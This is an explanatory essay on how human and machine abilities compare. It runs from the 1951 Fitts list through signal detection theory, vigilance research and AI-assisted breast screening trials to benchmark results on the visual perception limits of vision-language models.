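# Where people still perceive and judge better than machines, and how autonomous systems are designed around the gaps

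## The comparison between people and machines since 1951

Engineers who design a complex system, such as an airliner's cockpit or a power station's control room, have to decide which tasks to give to machines and which to people, a decision they call function allocation. Its aim, as Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues explain in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is to make the most of each side's strengths and limit the effect of its weaknesses. The decision depends on how people and machines compare, which changes as machines improve. In the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists considered people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns and exercising judgement. Machines now do much of this, and some, such as driverless cars, do it without a person approving each step. Where people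 still do better, designers need to compensate for what the machine lacks.

### The 1951 report

Systematic research on the question grew out of the Second World War, when armed forces brought in radar, sonar and faster aircraft within a few years. De Winter and Hancock (2021) recount in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* that, as a result, anti-aircraft gunners could not track fast planes, and pilots made serious errors while landing because the cockpit was cluttered or the altimeter had a confusing layout. Until then, psychologists had mostly selected and trained people to suit the equipment. Some now argued that engineers should fit the equipment to people, and they founded the field now called human factors science.

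In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body that was planning the country's future air traffic system, paid for a long-range plan for research on the people in that system. Ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University interviewed controllers, visited control centres and wrote a first draft during ten days in late August. More than twenty-five outside experts commented on the drafts. The final 84-page report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, appeared in March 1951 with Fitts as editor.

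The practical problem was the runway. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, many of them want to land at the same airport at about the same time, and they must all pass through one small piece of sky to do it. Controllers in 1951 kept waiting planes in stacks, usually moving one plane at a time from one altitude to another, and the delays occasionally ran to several hours. Better equipment could clearly help. How much of the controller's job it should take over was much less clear, and the psychologists sketched four possibilities:

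- full automation, with no human operators at all;
- automation with people watching over it, ready to step in;
- a mostly automatic system in which people routinely perform certain critical functions;
- control by people, with better displays, computers and communication links to help them.

They had doubts about the second arrangement from the start, because they thought that people make poor monitors.

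### The eleven abilities

To help choose among these arrangements, the group asked in general what people do better than machines. It answered with a list of eleven abilities, which later writers call the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

| People ahead of the machines of 1951 | Machines of 1951 ahead of people |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Reacting quickly to control signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
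| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Reasoning deductively (working out what follows from given rules), including computation |
| Reasoning inductively (drawing general principles from a mass of data) | Handling very complex operations, with many different things going on at once |
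| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues gave reasons for each entry. On detection, they wrote that the human eye can see the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night, and that at low energies the ear was far more efficient than any microphone of the time. But they added that engineers can build instruments that respond to kinds of energy that eyes and ears cannot detect.

Their example of perception was a person recognising their own car. The owner knows it in changing light, under varying amounts of dust and from different angles, although the pattern of light that reaches the eye is never the same twice. No engineer had built an instrument that versatile. Their example of judgement was an experienced controller who handles an emergency unlike any earlier one by drawing on similar cases he has seen or heard about. They attributed this ability largely to memory, because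 a person can recall the right piece of old information when it is needed. They concluded that a system would need people as long as some of its operations could not be reduced to fixed procedures.

The machines' advantage in speed was easier to measure. Even in ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control. In one test, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls.

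The evidence behind the eleven entries was uneven, and the psychologists admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. Laboratories had measured the limits of sight and hearing in detail. But the suggestion that people hold up better than machines under overload relied on a belief that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through in disasters that had completely knocked out automatic telephone exchanges. The evidence was weakest for judgement, which the group called a "nebulous" ability. They said that nobody had yet built it into a machine, so there was no machine performance to compare with the human one.

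### The rule that designers drew from it

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) states the simple rule that follows from taking the list literally, which is to automate the functions that machines perform better and assign the rest to the human operator. In a control tower, a computer would then calculate arrival times, and a controller would deal with a pilot who reports something nobody has met before. The rule appeals partly because it turns a dispute about design into a question about performance, which people can in principle settle by testing. Its many critics object, among other things, that it treats person and machine as rivals for separate tasks when the two usually have to work together.

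Fitts's group was more careful than the rule implies. They wrote that a design also has to take account of cost, training, maintenance, and the skills that operators lose when they stop using them. Their first recommendation was for more research on the relative abilities of people and machines, since they thought there were few rules to go by. They also cautioned, in making the comparison, that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Both halves of the list refer to "present-day machines", a phrase that is easy to lose when the eleven entries are reproduced without the rest of the chapter.

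By 1962 Fitts himself had turned against the exercise, and De Winter and Dodou quote him calling the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs some function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a device that did the job as well or better. If a machine could not match people, this would only mean that psychologists had not yet answered some basic questions. On this view, none of the six human entries would be permanent. Engineers have since used machine learning, a route Fitts did not describe, to train programs on examples until they can recognise faces, say, without first working out how people do it. The human advantage in a task can therefore disappear even if psychologists still don't understand how people perform it.

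### What people believed in 2015

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked whether people still agreed with the list's eleven statements. They surveyed 249 engineering master's students with an electronic voting system and 2,948 people in 103 countries through a crowdsourcing service. For each ability, respondents said whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans.

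They rated machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts's group had given to people. De Winter and Hancock report no such reversal for judgement. They also point out that, on a close reading, the 1951 text anticipates some of the disagreement. Its remark about instruments that register what eyes and ears cannot seems to be an example.

The survey recorded respondents' beliefs and did not test them against machines at any task, such as spotting a faint light or sorting photographs. The statements are also so general that two respondents could have had quite different tasks in mind. Someone who says machines are better at detection may be thinking of a smoke alarm or a radio telescope, and might answer differently about spotting a cyclist on an unlit road. The result is therefore good evidence that the 1951 list no longer matched what people thought of machines,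 but very weak evidence about whether people or machines would do better at any particular task.

Specialists have mostly moved in the same direction. Thomas Sheridan, an engineering professor who has studied automation for decades, considers the list well out of date. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan writes that modern sensors and computers clearly exceed people in many of the abilities at which Fitts judged people better. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that a two-column list should still guide how tasks are divided between people and machines, given that some machines match or beat people at work that once seemed uniquely human.

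People have gone on drawing up such lists anyway. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contains one for scientific research. Its machine column includes recognising patterns in complex data, which is related to the pattern perception that the 1951 list assigned to humans. Its human column includes choosing important questions, noticing that someone has framed a problem wrongly, and improvising in unfamiliar surroundings. Fitts's group also assigned improvisation to humans, and much of the rest resembles what they meant by judgement. The paper calls these divisions "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries" and recommends giving each task to whichever person or machine has demonstrated competence at it. That requires tests on particular tasks, and designing those tests requires more exact terms than the 1951 list used.

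### Detection, perception and judgement

Detection is noticing that a signal is present, such as a faint light, a sound or a tumour on a scan. Perception is working out from the signal which objects are there, how many there are, where they are and what they are doing. Judgement is deciding what to believe or do when no rule gives the answer, either by predicting an outcome or by weighing aims against each other.

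An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for a period without a person approving each step. In a driverless car, the automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving. Its operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may run.

De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, tested a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview pictures of nine instrument dials from a 1949 study by Walter Grether, one of Fitts's nine co-authors. Grether had timed 176 people reading the dials and counted their mistakes. The model scored the dials from 0 to 100 on eight statements, and its scores correlated strongly with both the errors and the reading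 times. However, the model rated the dials' designs and did not have to take readings from them, and de Winter and Eisma leave open how deeply it understood what it saw.

Detection, perception and judgement can fail separately. In the United States, a driver who meets a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out must generally stop and wait while children cross. Suppose a driverless car approaches such a bus with the low sun shining straight into its camera, and the glare hides the lights and the arm. Only detection has failed, because the software correctly identifies what remains in the image as a bus standing at the roadside, and driving carefully past would be a reasonable decision if that were all there was.

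On a cloudy day the same camera registers every flash, but the software mistakes the vehicle for a broken-down coach with its hazard lights on. The car's judgement is again not at fault, since a sensible driver might creep past a broken-down coach.

Suppose the car gets all of that right. It stops, the children cross, and the bus folds in its stop arm and switches off its lights. A boy on the kerb is looking back at a glove he dropped in the road. The car has detected and located him correctly, and the rule about school buses no longer requires it to wait. Whether it should wait anyway depends on how likely he is to run for the glove, and on how much a few seconds' delay matters compared with a small chance of hitting him. If the car pulls away at once, it has made an error of judgement even though it perceived everything correctly. Human drivers can also fail in each of these ways, because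 of dazzle, a careless glance or impatience.

A bystander could not tell the first failure from the second, because in both the car drives past the bus, as driverless cars have done on real roads. An engineer has to tell them apart, because a camera that copes better with glare won't help software that mistakes school buses for coaches. This can be hard, since the three abilities may not correspond to three parts of the machine. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise, has since early 2024 used what de Winter and Eisma describe as an end-to-end neural network, a single trained network that turns camera images into driving. Engineers cannot inspect a separate detection stage in such a network. They can still change one thing at a time in a test, such as adding glare to an otherwise identical scene, and watch whether the car stops.

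## Detecting weak and rare signals

Fitts's group judged detection mainly by the faintest light or sound that a person could notice. But someone who reports a light whenever there might be one will catch very faint flashes and also report many that never happened. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets, psychologists at the University of Michigan, used signal detection theory, which engineers had worked out for radar, to study human vision. The theory treats an observer's ability to tell a signal from background noise separately from the observer's readiness to say "yes". It works equally well for a person, a smoke alarm or a program that reads X-rays.

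### Sensitivity and threshold

A radar operator watching for aircraft sees spots on the screen even when no aircraft is present, because rain, birds and electrical noise also produce them. Most of these spots are dim. An aircraft usually produces a brighter spot, but the two ranges of brightness overlap, so a spot of middling brightness could come from an aircraft or from something else. The operator has to choose a brightness level, called the decision threshold, and report every spot above it.

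Reporting a real aircraft is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Reporting an aircraft that isn't there is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty cases in which the observer reports a signal. Lowering the threshold for reporting a signal raises both rates.

If the two ranges are bell curves of equal width, a single number, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), gives the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

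d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The value d' is the observer's sensitivity, and it stays the same when the threshold moves. An observer who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so d' is 0. Real data fit the equal-width assumption only roughly.

Suppose 1 case in 100 is real, and a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its d' is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9, which is good. Among 10,000 cases, 100 are real, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are true. The table shows results for the same detector at two other thresholds.

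| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 19% | 2.9 | 98 | about 1,900 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Strict | 73% | 1% | 2.9 | 73 | 99 | 42% |

Which row is best depends on what the errors cost. In the simplest version of the theory, where correct answers cost nothing, the observer should report a signal when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from noise:

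β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the proportion of cases that are real. With p at 1 in 100 the first factor is 99. If a miss costs no more than a false alarm, the observer should therefore report only when the evidence favours a signal by 99 to 1. If a miss costs 99 times as much, β falls to 1 and a much more lenient threshold is right. When signals are rare, then, an observer who wants few errors overall will let many of the real ones go.

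### The faintest light and sound

Threshold and sensitivity are easy to confuse in measurements of the human eye. Published estimates of the least light a person can see range from one rod (a cell that detects dim light) absorbing one photon to about a dozen rods each absorbing one. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of mice, attributes this spread to differences in how readily people say they saw something.

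Experimenters can get round the problem by making people choose between two intervals. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, sat three young men in a lightproof chamber for more than half an hour, then gave them pairs of one-millisecond intervals, each marked by a sound. A light source sent a single photon towards the eye in one interval of each pair, and the subject said which. In 2,420 trials they chose correctly 51.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it when the experimenters added data from a second light source. The subjects were right 60% of the time when they felt most confident.

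Any effect in the experiment would have been tiny, because the apparatus and the eye lose most photons. The experimenters estimated that only about 6% of these trials produced any signal in the retina, so a subject who got all of those right and guessed the rest would have scored 53%.

Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, dispute the finding that people can see a single photon. They asked five people to tell a dim flash from darkness, and also to say which of two dim flashes was brighter. If the brain had access to the signal from every photon, the first task would be easier, but people needed more light for it than for the second. They propose that the retina has a threshold, so that a signal gets through only if at least two photons register close together in a pool of about 2,000 rods. This would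 filter out most of the cells' random noise, but also single photons. They also report that in a near-identical repeat of the one-photon experiment, with more trials, people did no better than chance. People can see a flash of several photons, but the evidence that they can see just one is weak.

Instruments routinely count single photons. *Photon-number-resolving single-photon detector with a system detection efficiency of 98%* (2025) describes a superconducting device that registers about 98% of the photons sent to it, with about 20 false counts a second. Given the same pairs of one-millisecond intervals and light at its design wavelength, such a detector would pick the right interval about 98% of the time.

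Superconducting nanowire detectors work only at very low temperatures, and large arrays are hard to build because their many readout cables bring in heat. The array in *High-efficiency, high-count-rate 2D superconducting nanowire single-photon detector array* (2025) has 64 pixels. Cameras made of single-photon avalanche diodes are more practical. According to *Fast Vision in the Dark* (2025), which proposes them for vehicles on other planets, each pixel outputs a 1 if a photon arrived in a brief window and a 0 if none did, and the camera can take up to 100,000 frames a second.

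The ear compares better with machines. Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025) explain in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* that at the threshold of hearing the eardrum moves by about a picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom. They estimate that the least sound energy people can hear is comparable to the least light energy they can see. This threshold is at about zero on the decibel scale. Brüel & Kjær, a maker of measuring equipment, lists a laboratory microphone whose own noise is −2.5 decibels, weighted to match the ear's response, so it can measure sounds too quiet for people to hear.

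Small microphones like those in phones are noisier. *Performance Analysis and Design of an Optomechanical Microphone* (2026) cites a noise floor of 22 decibels for an optical design about four millimetres across, which was quieter than common commercial microphones on the market in 2014. A level of 22 decibels is about thirteen times the sound pressure at the zero mark. The comparison with human hearing is rough, because a microphone's noise figure adds up noise across the whole audible range while a hearing threshold is for a single tone, and the best small microphones may have improved since 2014. Still, the 1951 claim that the ear beats any microphone is false for the best laboratory equipment and probably true for many phone microphones.

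Engineers have made the most progress in sensing energy that people cannot detect at all, a possibility that Fitts's group added as a qualification. A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so it can pick out a pedestrian on an unlit road. Radar and lidar, which have no human equivalent, supply their own energy. Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and darkness, and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Lidar does something similar with laser pulses, often at wavelengths the eye cannot see, and gets much finer detail.

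Machines generally detect weak signals better than people do, and smell comes closest to being an exception. Laboratory instruments can identify traces of many chemicals that no one could smell, but they often need time and a prepared sample, whereas a person notices a gas leak on walking into a kitchen. The European standard method for measuring the strength of an odour, such as one from a sewage works, still uses a panel of people who sniff diluted samples, partly because an odour is by definition something people smell.

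In 2013 Lisa Skedung and colleagues found that people could distinguish by touch between a smooth surface and one with ripples only about 13 nanometres high. Microscopes that drag a tiny probe over a surface can measure even smaller bumps. But engineers have struggled to build a robot hand with sensors as dense and hard-wearing as skin, more because such sensors are hard to manufacture than because they lack sensitivity.

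### Long watches and rare targets

Laboratories measure detection thresholds in people who are alert, trained and expecting a signal within seconds. Many real detection jobs involve hours of waiting for a signal that rarely comes.

During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, to find out how long a person could keep watch. He published the main results in 1948. Volunteers sat alone for two hours in front of a plain dial whose pointer moved one step every second. About a dozen times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. The double jumps were easy to see, but volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

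Depending on the task, watchers either become less able to detect the signal or less willing to report it. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In other tasks, sensitivity held steady but watchers raised their threshold for reporting a signal. Rest breaks and shorter shifts are the obvious remedy for falling sensitivity. A rising threshold may respond to feedback, or to practice with more frequent signals.

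People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without a long wait. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The rarer tools were no harder to see, but people had got used to answering "no" and answered it sooner.

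Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were motor errors. They said people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no", and the effect disappeared when the experimenters let them correct their last answer. Wolfe's group replied with harder, more realistic pictures, and most of the misses remained even when people could correct their answers. In the group's later experiments, most of the effect came from a shift in the threshold, with little change in d'. According to the formula for β, this shift is right for someone who wants few errors overall, but it is a bad policy if the missed object is a bomb.

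The effect also occurs in experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers when the images were slipped into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half of the cases were positive. Radiologists in routine screening always work under the first condition. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

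Unlike a person, a program applies the same threshold to its ten-thousandth image as to its first, whether or not it has recently found a cancer. But because cancers are rare, most of its alarms may still be false.

### Machine detection in breast screening

Breast screening best shows how much this is worth in practice, because researchers have run a large randomised trial. The radiologist looks for a faint sign of cancer in a breast X-ray (a mammogram). Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, and many European programmes have two people read every image. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is easily confused with d', and the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears "specificity".

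A team led from Lund University ran the trial, known as MASAI, at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022 they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. Low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and the program marked suspicious spots for them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test the program alone.

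Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening with the AI program found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, at roughly 1.5% of women, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with the program. Even at that low false-alarm rate, most women whom doctors called back did not have cancer. In the AI-supported group 30% of them did, compared with 26% in the other.

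Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final figures of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

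Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 cases against 93. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and they did, with little more than half as many readings.

The hit rate rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. d' rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the improvement did not come only from radiologists being readier to raise an alarm. But the trial calculated the hit rate by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next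 screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish between these. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, the gain in useful detection is smaller than the hit rate suggests.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez welcomes the result but lists other limits. The trial took place in one country with one program and one type of X-ray machine, the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not record ethnicity. The trial also does not establish whether fewer women die. In November 2026, England began a much larger trial, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

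The evidence on programs working alone comes mostly from old images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's program with the first radiologist or other trained reader to see each of 115,973 British women's mammograms. The program caught 54.1% of cancers and the readers 43.7%. These rates are low because the study counted every cancer that doctors found in the following 39 months, including many that may not have been visible at the time. The program also raised slightly more false alarms, 5.7% against 4.8%. These figures give a d' of about 1.7 for the program and 1.5 for the readers, so the program was better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without, and it also flagged cases slightly more readily.

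Then the researchers ran the program live at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. At one of the two screening services it flagged 11.3% of women, while human first readers flagged 3.8%. At the other it flagged 12.3%, against 5.3% for the readers. The program still ranked cancers above healthy cases as reliably as it had on the old images. The problem was the threshold, which the researchers had chosen using images from 2016 and which was too lenient for those from 2023. They made it stricter after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A hospital that had bought the program because of its d' would have had to deal with many false alarms.

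Results also vary between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, pooled the accuracy of programs working alone. Accuracy here is the chance that a program scores a random cancer case above a random healthy one. The average was 89%, but the expected range in a new setting was from 73%, which is poor, to 96%.

Better detection by a program does not always benefit the patient, because people can overrule it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 women's past mammograms, a program replaced the second reader and people settled the disagreements. They correctly dismissed many of the program's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who turned out to have cancer.

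### The 1951 claim today

The account of human detection by Fitts's group still stands up well. A rested person in the dark can see a flash of a few photons, and the ear is still better than many small microphones. But the group's claim that people detect signals better than machines no longer holds for light or sound, where the best instruments register weaker signals than any person can. It was never true of long watches or rare targets, as Mackworth's dial experiments had already suggested three years before the group's report. In breast screening, the strongest evidence favours radiologists who work with a program over those who work without one, but it does not yet support leaving the program to work alone.

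A robot must also interpret the photons it detects. Its single-photon camera can record a spinning fan in very dim light, but only as a scatter of separate detections. The robot needs software to work out from those dots that there is a fan, and where its blades are. Researchers have few labelled recordings for training such software. *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) describes a simulator built to generate more.

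## Seeing what is in a picture

Finding a fan in a scatter of dots is a narrow task, and engineers have usually trained a separate program for each such task, such as finding faces or reading number plates. A vision-language model can answer almost any question about almost any picture, so it is the closest machine counterpart to what Fitts's group called perceiving patterns.

Current models can usually recognise a car in an ordinary photograph, although changes in weather, lighting or style cause problems. They have more trouble with questions that sound easier, such as how many keys are on a ring or which socket a tangled cable leads to.

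### How a model and a person take in a picture

A language model splits text into small chunks called tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. To handle a picture, a typical vision-language model first cuts it into a grid of small squares. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 4,096 squares if each is 16 pixels wide. A part of the network called the vision encoder turns each square, or each small group of squares, into a visual token, which is a list of numbers that represents what is there. The model puts the visual tokens next to the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time, giving more weight at each step to the earlier tokens that seem relevant.

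The encoder normally runs once per picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes today's models as working from a fixed sequence of visual tokens. A model can shift weight between parts of that sequence as it writes out its reasoning, but it gets no new view of the picture. If the encoder has blurred two neighbouring threads into one, later reasoning cannot separate them.

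People take in a picture by moving their eyes, typically about three times a second. They see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, roughly the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. In the 1960s the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a painting, and found that the path of their gaze changed with the question he asked them about it.

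Someone counting sheep in a photograph might take a white shape for one sheep, notice a fifth leg, and look again to find a lamb standing behind its mother. Zhang and colleagues call this active observation. Each look tests a guess about the scene, and the result determines where the person looks next. This process can fail, as in a 1978 study of chest X-rays they cite, in which radiologists had never looked directly at about 30% of the lung nodules they missed.

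### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer in about a minute. (This is a different Kelly from the one whose team tested Google's breast-screening program.) Of these questions, 316 come with a picture. One is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of the picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

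The researchers, who work at Google, arranged the questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that use different names, colours or layouts but test the same skill at about the same difficulty. Every model answered every question six times, without tools such as a web search or a calculator.

Repeated attempts allow two measures of success. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model answers correctly in c out of n attempts, the estimates are:

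pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six attempts. Its score for a single attempt is 83%. Any four attempts include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

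A programmer who can test each piece of code may care most about pass@k, since one good attempt is enough. Pass^k is the better guide for a robot that acts on its first answer thousands of times a day. The exam's strictest score requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The table shows the results for three leading models and for GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model.

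| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | Right on all sixteen attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes cluster on a few questions. If they were random, its chance of getting all sixteen attempts right would be 0.978^16, or about 70%, but the measured figure is 92.4%. Random mistakes would also put the second column at practically 100%, because four tries would almost always include a correct one, and the third at about 91.5%. Instead, the first three columns are nearly the same, so the model must get a few questions wrong almost every time, while it almost never misses the rest.

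Judging from the numbers, about a dozen of the 544 questions are bad in this way. They can spoil at most a dozen of the 136 families, or 9%, however often anyone repeats the questions. In the test, they spoiled about ten families.

Clustered mistakes are easier to predict than random ones, because a model that has answered a question correctly several times will probably do so again. But they are harder to correct, because asking again or taking a majority vote over several attempts does not help if the model repeats the same wrong answer.

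A second model may not help much either, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions about how objects are placed in a scene, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That question was answered wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three had 11 wrong answers in total. Weaker models also make more scattered mistakes, which is why GPT-6 Luna scores ten points higher with four tries.

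The questions a model will get wrong are hard to predict. When one of the twelve best models gave any wrong answer in a family of four similar questions, it usually erred on only one of them and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. A model that fails to count one set of mugs can usually count three similar sets, so it does not simply lack the ability to count.

### Counting, tracing and partly hidden objects

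Kelly and colleagues had an AI model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second AI model attributed 72%. Only 58% of the questions came with a picture, so these errors were more common than they would be if wrong answers were spread evenly across questions. The most frequent were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. About one in six failures involved a partly covered object, such as a key in a bunch on a ring.

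The 73% figure pools results from all 18 models, and the weaker ones gave most of the wrong answers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 90% of the vision families entirely right, compared with 98% in mathematics and 89% in reasoning and language. The 89% is rough because there were only 18 reasoning families, but vision is no longer clearly the best model's weak area on this exam.

People and the models found different questions hard. In a trial of a larger pool of 315 candidate questions, people did worst on the mathematical ones (76% right) and best on the visual ones (84%). The models did best on the mathematical questions (98% on average) and worst on the visual ones (83%). Rankings of 19 narrower skills by difficulty for people and for models had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models nearly always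 got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models.

The gap is much larger on harder pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, covering 21 visual abilities. Three adults, working independently, had to answer each question correctly within 60 seconds, and they could zoom in. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested in November 2026, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly within three tries. On the 131 counting questions it scored only 27.5%, and no other model did better.

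In some failures, the models seem to have reported what a picture of that kind usually contains. One picture has a speech bubble containing the meaningless word "cirto", which four leading models read as "grito", the Spanish for "shout", on every try. A drawing of a fox has its head facing the viewer and its eyes turned to the left, and all four models said on every try that it was looking at the viewer. Another picture contains 106 rings of a particular colour, and the models' counts ranged from 16 to 171.

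Zhang and colleagues designed their test, ActiveVision, around tasks that nobody can do at a glance. In one, the viewer follows a rope that winds over and under itself from end to end and lists the labels along the way. In another, the viewer counts the cloth patches whose outline matches a template. The test has 17 such tasks, with five pictures each. A program first draws the exact shapes, so the researchers know the right answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into something like a photograph.

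Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds a picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. It could solve 2 of the 85 without seeing the picture. The high human score also suggests that the image generator rarely spoiled a picture by changing what was in it.

The models tended to undercount, and the more there was to count, the larger the share they missed. When following a path, most lost it within the first step or two, and no model followed a whole path correctly in 18 complete runs of the test.

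Two of the tasks involved identifying which parts of a pair of pictures differed. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 found 27% of the real differences and reported a difference in 21% of the cases where there was none. In signal detection theory, that is a d' of about 0.2, which is close to guessing. At its higher reasoning settings, it found none of the differences and raised no false alarms, the same result as always answering "no".

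*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had already reported tracing errors in an earlier test based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three bins. A model switched lines where they crossed, and so matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% on the full set of 388 questions, compared with 94.1% for 16 adults. On counting stacked blocks, some hidden behind others, the best model score was 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

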